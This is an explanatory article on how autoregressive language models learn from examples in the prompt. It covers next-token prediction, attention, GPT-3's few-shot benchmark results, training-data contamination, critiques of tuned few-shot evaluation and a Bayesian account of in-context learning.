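# Autoregressive language models and few-shot learning from the prompt

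## Next-token prediction and few-shot prompting

An autoregressive language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It writes by picking a next piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. The GPT, Claude and Llama families all work this way. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported that GPT-3, a large model of this type from OpenAI, could often do a task after a few worked examples in its input, with no further training. The paper called this in-context learning, and the name is still used, although researchers disagree about how much learning takes place.

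The prompt is the text a person supplies before the model starts to write. The context is everything the model conditions on at a given moment, which means the prompt, any earlier conversation and the model's own output so far.

### Predicting one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are roughly words, but other languages are split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. In their example of next-token prediction, a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Adding "all" to the text changes the probabilities, and "the" rises to 0.77.

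Multiplying such predictions together gives the probability of a whole text:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=p(x_1)\times p(x_2\mid x_1)\times p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\times\cdots\times p(x_T\mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})$$

Here $x_1$ is the first token and $x_T$ the last, and each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. This factorisation is an identity of probability theory and holds for any distribution over sequences. The approximation comes in with the network, which has to estimate each factor. (Other designs exist, such as the diffusion models that Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, tested, which refine many positions of a text in parallel.)

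In training, the network receives real text and predicts the next token at every position. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. The sum of these penalties is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The probability of the text is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to −ln 0.1, or about 2.30 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The middle token accounts for most of the loss. If the model had given it 0.5 as well, the total would have been 1.61. Papers usually report the average per token,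 here 0.77 nats, or the exponential of that average, called the perplexity, here about 2.15.

Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower this loss on a very large body of text. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences that show what a network can learn in the process. Knowing some arithmetic helps it predict the end of "The square root of 4 is", and another sentence requires knowing who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. A network can learn prejudice in the same way, since a model whose training text often includes "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with male pronouns. The loss contains no term for tasks, instructions or worked examples, so the ability to use them was somewhat surprising.

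### Weights, attention and the context window

A model's weights hold whatever it retains from training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens. The weights don't change when someone uses the finished model. Only the context and the activations, the temporary numbers the network computes as it processes the context, vary from one prompt to the next. Any improvement from the prompt alone has to come from changes in the context and activations.

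Most large language models are transformers, a type of network built around an operation called attention. Attention lets each position in the text collect information from earlier positions. The network keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for every token. From each vector it computes three more: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes these as a request, an address and a stored content. The output $h_i$ for position $i$ is a weighted average of the contents, with weights $a_{ij}$ that come from scores $s_{ij}$:

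$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i1}}+\dots+e^{s_{ii}}},\qquad h_i=a_{i1}v_1+\dots+a_{ii}v_i$$

The product $q_i\cdot k_j$ is large when the key $k_j$ matches the query $q_i$, and scaling the scores using $d_k$, the dimension of the key vectors, keeps them in a workable range. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their values enter the average with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The average stops at $v_i$ because a token may draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Without that restriction, during training the network could look up the token it has to predict.

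One such operation is an attention head. A transformer runs many heads in parallel, passes the result at each position through another small network, and repeats this in every layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each. Depth matters because a later layer can match tokens on features that an earlier layer computed. At the last position of a prompt, the network can therefore draw on every earlier example, and how much it draws on each depends on the text itself.

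The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Text outside the window has no direct effect on the output. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens. Current models accept hundreds of thousands, and some accept more, though a model may use some parts of a long context better than others.

To generate text, a program can take the most probable token every time, or it can sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability. In the example above, sampling would draw "all" about 44 times in 100. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore give different answers. This variation from sampling differs from prompt sensitivity, which is the change in a model's answers when someone rewords or rearranges the prompt but leaves the task the same. Whichever method the program uses, the chosen token joins the context and every later prediction depends on it.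 The procedure never erases a token, so a bad early choice stays in the text.

### Base models and post-trained models

A model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. If the prompt is a question followed by "A:", an answer is a likely continuation because the training data contain many questions followed by answers. If the prompt is only a question, the model might answer it or continue with a second question, as if the text were a quiz sheet.

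Most people use assistants that have also gone through post-training. Jurafsky and Martin divide this into instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with suitable responses; preference alignment, which makes favoured answers more likely; and reinforcement learning for reasoning. All three change the weights. The finished assistant still predicts tokens from a context, much of which the user may not see. Developers generally put a system prompt, a text that sets the model's role and tone, before the conversation. Jurafsky and Martin show how the model receives this prompt and the user's question as a single sequence.

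Experiments on in-context learning have used both base and post-trained models, and a result for one may not hold for the other. The GPT-3 described in 2020 was a base model. A post-trained model has already been trained to follow instructions, so its success on a new instruction is weaker evidence that next-token prediction alone produced the skill.

### What a few-shot prompt looks like

A demonstration is a worked example of a task, an input together with its output. This prompt has three demonstrations and then a query, the input that still needs an answer:

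> Review: The plot drags and the jokes fall flat.
> Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast.
> Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: I checked my watch four times in the first hour.
> Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: I would happily see it again tomorrow.
> Sentiment:

The prompt contains no description of the task, so the model can use only the pattern of reviews and labels. The likely continuation is a label for the last review.

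Researchers score the result in one of two ways. They can compare the probabilities the model gives to the candidate answers, such as "positive" and "negative", as the next token. Suppose the correct answer is "positive", and the model gives it 0.30 and "negative" 0.06. Researchers count this as correct, even though 64 per cent of the probability is on other tokens and the model would often produce neither label if it generated text freely.

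Comparing total probabilities puts longer answers at a disadvantage. An answer of three tokens at 0.5 each has a total probability of 0.125 and would lose to a one-token answer at 0.2. Brown and colleagues therefore compared likelihood per token on most multiple-choice tasks. On three datasets they got better results by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which discounts phrases that are likely in any context. For example, if one candidate has a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.01 without it, and another has 0.01 and 0.001, the first has the higher probability after the question, but the second has the higher ratio, 10 against 2.

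The other method is to let the model write and compare its text with a reference answer. For free-form tasks, Brown and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts (four, in their case) and extends each one. They scored the output by exact match or by its overlap with the reference. This method is closer to how people use a model, but it penalises right answers in the wrong format. An accuracy figure therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the scoring rule, and all three need to match before two figures are comparable.

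### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

A zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations, so the model has to work from an instruction such as "Label each review as positive or negative". A one-shot prompt contains one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt contains several. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100, about as many as fit in their model's 2,048-token context window. Some older papers use "zero-shot" more broadly, for any method that leaves the weights unchanged, even if the prompt includes demonstrations.

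Fine-tuning is the older approach. A developer collects labelled examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and trains the model further on them, which changes its weights. Fine-tuned models held many of the best benchmark scores when GPT-3 appeared. But each new task needs its own dataset, and a large model trained on narrow data can learn to rely on accidental features of that data and then perform poorly on other data. Prompting requires neither the dataset nor the training run, but its effect lasts only while the examples remain in the context. The user has to supply them again each time, and they take up part of the context window.

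### Recognising a task and learning one

The demonstrations above could help in two ways. A model trained on the web has seen many film reviews with verdicts attached, so the prompt may only indicate that the task is to sort reviews by sentiment, which the model already learned to do in training. Or the model may learn the rule itself from the examples. Brown and colleagues left the question open and thought the answer would differ by task. They thought the ability to translate must come from training, whereas unscrambling words or using an invented word seemed more likely to be new to the model.

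Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, made the distinction precise. Task recognition is the use of the prompt to identify a task that the model already learned in training. In their formulation, a model that does only this uses the inputs $x_i$ and the labels $y_i$ but takes nothing from the way they are paired:

$$p(y\mid x_{\text{test}},\{(x_i,y_i)\})=p(y\mid x_{\text{test}},\{x_i\},\{y_i\})$$

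Swapping the labels among the three reviews does not change such a model's answer. Task learning means using the prompt to acquire an input-output rule that training did not supply, and it requires the pairing of inputs with labels. If the prompt labelled bad reviews "7" and good ones "2", the model could work out which number to give the last review only from those pairs.

The distinction between task recognition and task learning is not sharp. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might handle odd labels by mapping the pattern back to concepts from training, which could count as an advanced form of recognition. Papers also define the terms differently. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) defines recognition as identifying the set of possible labels, and task learning as choosing the correct one. Under the 2023 definition,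 a model could recognise the task and then label a review correctly from prior knowledge alone. A claim that a model component "does recognition" could therefore be using either definition.

### Models that train on examples directly

Language models develop in-context learning from training on ordinary text. Brown and colleagues suggested that documents sometimes repeat the same small task several times, so a model can predict the next token better by picking up the pattern from earlier in the document.

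Theorists often study instead a transformer trained only on sequences of examples. In the standard case, which Zhao sets out, each sequence has its own hidden rule $w$. The network receives inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with outputs $y_i=x_i^\top w$ (plus some noise, in many versions) and has to predict the output for a new input. With one-dimensional inputs and $w=3$, the sequence might be 1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 → ?, and the correct answer is 12. Because $w$ changes from one sequence to the next, the network cannot store the answer in its weights and can reach a low loss only by inferring the rule from the context.

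Some transformers are trained directly to learn from examples in the prompt, on tasks where the ideal answer has a known formula. Experiments with these models show what a transformer can do with examples. Whether a network trained on web text does the same thing when its prompt contains three film reviews is a separate empirical question, and much of the debate over theories of in-context learning is about this.

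### Kinds of evidence

Research on prompting comes from five kinds of work, which suit different questions. Benchmark measurement establishes how often a model gets tasks right, and how that changes with its size and the number of demonstrations. It seldom separates recognizing a task from learning it, because both raise the score when the examples are labelled correctly. Mathematical work derives what an ideal predictor would do with a prompt, or what a transformer can compute, under stated assumptions about the data. Other evidence is needed to show whether a real model behaves that way. Training experiments test causes by building a small model from scratch, changing its training data and observing whether the ability appears, but these models are far simpler than those in use.

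Researchers who study model internals look for the attention heads and activations that carry information from the demonstrations to the answer, and test them by removing or replacing them. This requires access to the weights, which the makers of many commercial models do not release. Experiments that alter the prompt can be done without the weights. A researcher changes the labels, the order or the wording, keeps everything else fixed and records the effect on the output. These experiments are most directly relevant to reliability, meaning how consistently a model gives correct outputs when the same task comes in different forms, and to controllability, meaning how far a developer or user can determine what the model does and keep other text in the context from changing it.

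## The GPT-3 experiments

Researchers had prompted language models before GPT-3, with weak results. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, answered 4 per cent of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about the content of Wikipedia. It scored 55 on CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, more than 35 points below the best fine-tuned systems of 2020. The training loss of language models falls smoothly as the models grow, and Brown and colleagues guessed that the ability to use examples in a prompt would also improve with size.

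### Eight models and three kinds of prompt

To test this, OpenAI trained eight models of nearly the same design, with between 125 million and 175 billion weights. Strictly, only the largest is GPT-3. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens, about 60 per cent of them from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from other web pages, books and Wikipedia. All eight had the 2,048-token window. Because the training text and its amount were the same, differences between the models come mainly from size.

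Brown and colleagues tested the models on more than two dozen existing benchmarks and several tasks of their own, with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as they found useful, usually 10 to 100. For most benchmarks, a program drew a separate set of demonstrations at random from the task's training set for each test question, so a few-shot score is an average over many different prompts. This average reduces the effect of one lucky choice of examples, but it doesn't show how much any single answer depended on its examples.

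The zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts sometimes differed in more than the number of demonstrations. For translation, the zero-shot prompt phrased the request as a question, while the other prompts dropped the question and presented each demonstration as a sentence, an equals sign and its translation. An improvement from zero-shot to one-shot on such a task therefore combines the effects of the example and the new wording.

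GPT-3's scores are no longer impressive. Current frontier models add five-digit numbers and answer school science questions almost without error, and developers now compare them on far harder tests. They also depend much less on demonstrations than GPT-3 did. The comparison within the study is still useful because it shows that the same weights produced very different scores from different prompts.

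### What demonstrations added on existing benchmarks

The gain from demonstrations varied widely across tasks. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy in per cent, except in the rows for translation and DROP. The translation row gives BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, and the DROP row gives F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer.

| Task | No demonstration | One | Several | Best earlier system |
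|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Romanian to English (BLEU) | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
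| DROP (reading with numbers, F1) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

With 64 demonstrations in the prompt, accuracy on WebQuestions nearly tripled. The demonstrations were other questions with their answers, so they could hardly have supplied the missing facts. The weights must already have held many answers that the model failed to give when given only the question. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions, or the style of the expected answers, were unlike most of the training text, and that the examples let the model adapt. TriviaQA also tests stored facts, but GPT-3 scored 64.3% there without examples, so it had less to gain from them.

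Translation from Romanian is an even clearer case. One pair of sentences raised GPT-3's score from 19.9 to 38.6, and the other 63 pairs added less than a point. Nobody could learn Romanian from one sentence, so the knowledge came from training, and the example and the change of wording that came with it led the model to use that knowledge. When translating into Romanian, GPT-3 scored only 21.0, compared with 38.5 for the best system, so demonstrations did not make up for its weakness in writing Romanian.

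GPT-3's results on LAMBADA show how much the form of the examples can matter. The task is to supply the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates that the next word must be the last, so a language model puts some of its probability on words that would continue the sentence. In the zero-shot test, GPT-3 received the plain passage and got 76.2 per cent right. For the one-shot and few-shot tests, Brown and colleagues replaced the last word with a blank and put the answer after an arrow: "Alice went to visit her friend \_\_\_\_\_. → Bob". With one example in this format, accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent. The format is unusual, and they suggested that the models needed several examples to recognise it. With 15 examples, it was clear that exactly one word should follow, and accuracy rose to 86.4 per cent. Most of the gain came from the format, since a few-shot run without the blanks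 scored 77.8 per cent.

Some of the smaller models did worse in this format even with 15 examples. The 125-million-weight model fell from 42.7 per cent with no examples to 22.0 with 15. The 2.7-billion-weight model rose from 67.1 to 78.1, beating the previous record, held by a model more than six times its size.

Examples in the prompt also influenced what kind of text GPT-3 wrote. When Brown and colleagues gave it the opening of a news story, it often treated the opening as a tweet and wrote replies. Adding three earlier news articles to the prompt fixed this. About 80 readers then tried to tell its short articles from real ones and were right 52 per cent of the time, close to chance, compared with 86 per cent for articles from a deliberately bad model.

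Adding examples to the prompt barely changed GPT-3's score on ARC-Challenge. The scoring rule may be part of the reason. The researchers compared the probabilities of the listed answers, so GPT-3 did not need examples to learn what an answer should look like, and examples about other questions do not supply scientific knowledge the model lacks. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because examples raised its score by almost 8 points on OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice science test with the same scoring rule.

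SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, allows a comparison with fine-tuned models. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model, averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. The best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. On development data, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to pass BERT-Large.

GPT-3's scores on individual tasks varied widely around the average. On COPA, a test of everyday causes and effects, it scored 92.0, within three points of the best system. WiC asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "board" in "room and board" and in a sentence about nailing boards across windows. GPT-3 scored 49.4 on it, where guessing gives 50. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the task and none worked. GPT-3 was also weak on ANLI, which asks whether one text follows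 from another. All the smaller models scored at chance, about 33 per cent, and GPT-3 reached 40 on one of the three rounds. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that these weak results came from GPT-3 reading text in only one direction. In a bidirectional model, each sentence can affect how the network represents the other.

### Tasks invented for the study

Film reviews, translations and quiz questions are all common on the web, so high scores on them say little about whether a model can acquire a new rule from a prompt. Brown and colleagues therefore made up five tasks with distorted words. For each they took 10,000 common English words, distorted them in one way and asked for the original. The few-shot prompts contained 100 demonstrations. Accuracy is in per cent:

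| Task | Example | No demonstration | One | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Anagram, two letters fixed at each end | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Rotate the letters back | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagram, one letter fixed at each end | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
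| Reverse the letters | stcejbo → objects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

These results are the study's best evidence of task learning. GPT-3 could rarely do the tasks from an instruction alone, its training text was unlikely to contain them, and its accuracy rose steeply with examples. The tasks are also harder for a language model than they look, because GPT-3's input consists of tokens, which do not show spelling directly. In the anagram tasks, GPT-3 also has to search for a word that fits.

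The evidence is not conclusive. In the sample prompts, all five tasks have the same instruction, "Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word", which poorly describes removing punctuation marks. Some of the rise from 8.3 to 67.2 must come from the examples clarifying the instruction, which would also help a model that already had the skill. GPT-3 may have learned the skill in training, since web pages contain words with spaces or dots between the letters. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be certain the tasks were absent from the training data.

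On reversed words, GPT-3 got fewer than one in 200 right, even with 100 examples in the prompt. Reversal is a simple rule, each input has only one correct answer, and 100 examples are enough to make the rule clear. In these experiments, demonstrations seem to have helped only where the network could already carry out the necessary operation or something close to it.

A smaller test used invented words. The researchers defined a "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, and GPT-3 wrote, "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift." The word's meaning can only have come from the prompt. However, using a newly defined word in a sentence is a familiar exercise, and the test had five sentences, which the researchers judged themselves. All five were plausible, though the one for "to screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, used the fragment "screeghed at each other".

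### Arithmetic

For arithmetic, Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems of each type, in the form "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exact answers. With 50 demonstrations, accuracy fell quickly as the numbers got longer:

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

GPT-3 multiplied two-digit numbers correctly 29.2 per cent of the time when given several demonstrations. Demonstrations helped most on tasks the model could do some of the time without them. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 76.9 per cent with no demonstrations to 99.6 per cent with one. On four-digit addition, it was 4.0 per cent with none, 14.0 per cent with one and 25.5 per cent with several.

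A model could get such scores by memorising sums from the web. To check, the researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. An equivalent search found 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. The searches would have missed sums in some other formats, such as columns, but 17 matches are far too few to account for 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-3's wrong answers also suggest that it was calculating, since it often made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1.

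Even so, GPT-3 had not acquired a general method of addition. Its accuracy on three-digit numbers was 80.2 per cent. If it got each digit right independently with the same probability, that probability would be about 0.93, and its accuracy would be roughly 75 per cent on four digits and 69 per cent on five. The actual figures were about 25 and 10 per cent, so whatever procedure the network used worked mainly on short numbers.

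### Does a larger model learn more from examples?

Brown and colleagues averaged 42 benchmarks and found that few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did. They took this as a sign that larger models are better at learning in context, although they warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure. Individual tasks don't all follow the pattern. This table shows how many percentage points demonstrations added to the zero-shot score, for four of the eight models:

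| Task | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 3.7 | 15.0 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| SuperGLUE average | 9.6 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| SAT analogies | −5.1 | −3.5 | 0.8 | 11.5 |
| TriviaQA | 2.8 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores grows steadily with model size on WebQuestions and SuperGLUE. On TriviaQA it peaks and then narrows, because the largest model already does well with no examples. A gap in percentage points can grow simply because all the scores are rising. On WebQuestions, demonstrations roughly tripled the scores of both the smallest model (from 1.8 to 5.5 per cent) and the largest (from 14.4 to 41.5 per cent), so by that measure the largest model was no better at using examples than the smallest.

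The SAT analogy results are harder to explain away. These old college-entrance questions ask which pair of words has the same relation as a given pair. Adding examples to the prompt lowered the smallest model's score but raised the largest model's from 53.7 to 65.2 per cent. The average college applicant scored 57 per cent. Accuracy on the symbol-removal task rose even more sharply with model size. With 100 demonstrations, the smallest model got 0.1 per cent right, the 13-billion-parameter model 27.3 per cent and GPT-3 67.2 per cent.

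Some of the improvement with size may have come from a better ability to follow a format. Several of the smaller models scored zero on WiC without demonstrations. Guessing between two labels gives 50 per cent, so a score of zero suggests that they were not producing valid labels. A single demonstration can correct that without teaching anything about word senses. The averages combine such cases with real gains in skill.

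### Test questions in the training data

A model trained on much of the web may also have been trained on the benchmark questions. OpenAI tried to prevent this by deleting passages of the training text that shared 13 consecutive words with a test or development set. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. Brown and colleagues found the bug after training, when retraining the model would have cost too much.

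To find out how much overlap with the training data had affected GPT-3's scores, the researchers marked every test question that shared a run of words, usually 8 to 13 long, with that data. They then scored the model again on the remaining questions. They had marked more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed. On LAMBADA, they marked 43 per cent of the passages, and accuracy was 86.0 per cent on the unmarked ones and 86.4 per cent overall.

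Two benchmarks seemed more affected by overlap with the training data. The researchers found 132 of the 273 Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to, in the training data, and GPT-3's accuracy was 2.4 points lower on the clean questions. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations, accuracy was 89.9 per cent on the marked questions and 79.3 per cent on the clean ones. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the researchers suspected that the marked questions were easier. They could not prove this and put an asterisk on both results. They also dropped five benchmarks because the training data contained almost all of their text.

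The clean questions may differ in difficulty from the marked ones, and an easier clean set could cancel out the effect of memorisation. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" acknowledges this weakness in the check but describes it as unlikely to have occurred on so many benchmarks at once. The check revealed very little about reading-comprehension tests. In one of them, QuAC, it marked all but 38 of the 7,353 questions, although in the cases inspected the training data contained the passage and not the questions or answers.

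The check also searches only for particular test items, and a model can recognise a *task* without having trained on any of them. Thousands of other translations or quiz questions in the training data would be enough. An uncontaminated benchmark can therefore still fail to separate task recognition from task learning.

### The labelled data behind a few-shot score

Another weakness of the few-shot results is how the researchers chose the prompts. More demonstrations usually helped, but not always, so where a task had separate development and test sets, Brown and colleagues tried several numbers of demonstrations on the development set and used the best one for the test. They also tried different phrasings for some tasks. A prompt with 30 examples could therefore have been chosen using hundreds of labelled examples.

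Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected that using extra labelled examples to choose a prompt is not few-shot learning as a user would experience it. Someone with only five labelled examples has none left over for comparing prompts. They called the usual practice "tuned" few-shot learning and argued that researchers should count every labelled example that influenced the prompt. Under that rule, a tuned prompt should be compared with a model trained on all of those examples.

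They then measured how well models perform when someone has to choose the prompt using only the examples in it. The main test was LAMA, a collection of facts such as Dante's place of birth, with about 12 alternative phrasings for each of 41 relations. They gave five examples to each of nine models, including GPT-3 and three smaller versions of it. One selection method, cross-validation, puts four of the five examples in the prompt and records the probability the model gives to the right answer for the fifth. It repeats this with each example held out in turn, for each phrasing, and selects the phrasing with the best total.

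Phrasings chosen in this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best available phrasing. They recovered only 20 to 40 per cent of the difference between an average phrasing and the best one. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation picked the best phrasing 21 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for a random choice. Raising the number of examples to 40 made no consistent difference in the models tested, which had up to 6.7 billion weights. The results were similar on three SuperGLUE tasks, including WiC.

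The objection is sound, but subtracting 5 to 7 points from GPT-3's published scores would not correct them. Perez and colleagues compared different phrasings with five examples, whereas the GPT-3 researchers often searched over the number of examples. Perez and colleagues also defined the "best" phrasing as the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data, and the top scorer in such a comparison tends to be partly lucky. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 had 32 examples for every task, so extra data could only have been used to choose the phrasing, and trying several phrasings did not help on WiC.

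Their paper also qualifies the comparison with BERT-Large, which needed about 125,000 examples. Other researchers had fine-tuned small models on 32 examples per task. On SuperGLUE's development data, three such systems averaged between 74.1 and 77.3, while GPT-3 averaged 73.2. The best of them, ADAPET, fell to about 73 when Perez and colleagues chose its training settings without extra labelled data. With equal numbers of examples, prompting a very large model therefore did about as well as fine-tuning a small one. Prompting had the practical advantage of using a single set of weights for every task.

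The scores also depend on which examples are in the prompt. GPT-3 scored 55.3 on the WiC development set, but 51.4 when Brown and colleagues reran the same questions with another random draw of demonstrations. Differences of a few points between conditions on the smaller benchmarks are therefore weak evidence, and later experiments found that the order and format of the examples can matter much more.

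### What the researchers doubted

Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the benchmarks left much unexplained. They defined "in-context learning" to cover both task learning and task recognition, and described a range of possibilities between the two. At one end, the training data contains examples just like those in the prompt. Further along, it contains the same task in another format, or a general task such as question answering in another style. At the far end, the model learns the skill entirely from the prompt.

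Their own results fall at different points along this range. Romanian translation belongs near the recognition end, since one example produced nearly all of the improvement. WebQuestions probably belongs there too, because the examples could not have contained the facts. Symbol removal is the best candidate for learning from scratch, with the reservations about its instruction and about spaced-out words on the web. Arithmetic is hard to place because GPT-3 could do much of it with no examples, yet examples raised its accuracy on four-digit sums sixfold. The researchers added that it is also unclear which skills people learn from scratch.

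"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also raises doubts that scale alone would be enough. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, but only after training on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime. The training loss also gives every token equal weight, whether or not it matters to the meaning. The paper says that prediction alone would probably reach a limit, and suggests adding reinforcement learning and training on human judgements, both now standard parts of post-training.

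Later tests that separate learning from recognition give the model demonstrations with wrong or arbitrary labels.

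## Mathematical accounts of learning from the prompt

The GPT-3 experiments showed that demonstrations help, but not why training on next-token prediction should make a model use them. Mathematical work offers several explanations.

### Why prediction rewards identifying the text

A hypothetical training text consists of film reviews with labels. In 90 per cent of the documents, good reviews are labelled "positive" and bad ones "negative". In the other 10 per cent, the labels are flipped. The labellers are careless, so in both kinds of document a label follows the document's convention only 90 per cent of the time.

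A network that uses only the current review has to rely on overall frequencies. The flipped label appears with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and predicting 0.18 every time gives an average loss of 0.471 nats per label. A network that has identified the document's convention can predict 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the average loss to 0.325 nats. Using the earlier labels to identify the convention therefore reduces the average loss by up to 0.146 nats per label, and training favours weights that achieve some of this reduction.

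The same holds for text in general. If $p$ is the true distribution of the text and $q$ is the model, the expected loss at a position splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]=H(x_t\mid x_{<t})+\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

The entropy $H$ is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each token its true probability given the *whole* context. The word likely to follow "Paris" differs between a travel guide and a retelling of the Iliad, so a good predictor has to infer which one it is continuing.

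### A weighted average over tasks

Let $\theta$ stand for the latent task, meaning the convention that produced the text but that the text never states. Let $C$ be the demonstrations, $x$ the new input and $y$ a possible answer. The rules of probability then give the ideal prediction:

$$p(y\mid x,C)=\sum_{\theta}p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid C),\qquad p(\theta\mid C)=\frac{p(C\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}p(C\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')}$$

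The first equation averages the answers each task would give, weighting each by the probability of its task given the demonstrations. It assumes that the new input alone gives no clue to the task, and that the demonstrations carry no further information about the answer once the task is known. The second equation is Bayes' rule. The prior $p(\theta)$ is how common the task was in training, and the likelihood $p(C\mid\theta)$ is how well the task accounts for the demonstrations.

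In the review example, suppose the prompt contains only flipped demonstrations. Each one multiplies the weight of the ordinary task by 0.1 and the weight of the flipped task by 0.9:

| Flipped demonstrations | Weight of ordinary task | Weight of flipped task | Probability of flipped task | Probability of a flipped answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
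| 2 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.0729 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

After two demonstrations, for example, the probability of a flipped answer is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. It levels off at 0.90, because labels in flipped documents are noisy too. The probability rises steeply because each demonstration multiplies the odds that the document has flipped labels by nine. With a prior of one in a million for flipped labels, those odds would not exceed 1 until the seventh demonstration, and with a prior of zero they would stay at zero.

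The example doesn't fit neatly into either task recognition or task learning. The answer depends on how the prompt pairs reviews with labels, which is the defining feature of task learning for Pan and colleagues, but both tasks were in the training text, and the prompt only selects between them. The same formula can also describe learning a task that wasn't in the training text. If $\theta$ is the slope $w$ in $y=wx$, and every slope has some prior probability, a few demonstrations can identify a slope that no training document used. Calling in-context learning "Bayesian" therefore doesn't settle how much learning takes place, which depends on the range of tasks in the prior.

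The formula also does not specify how the network works internally, since a perfect predictor would output these probabilities whether or not any of its activations represented $\theta$.

### Prompts that do not look like training text

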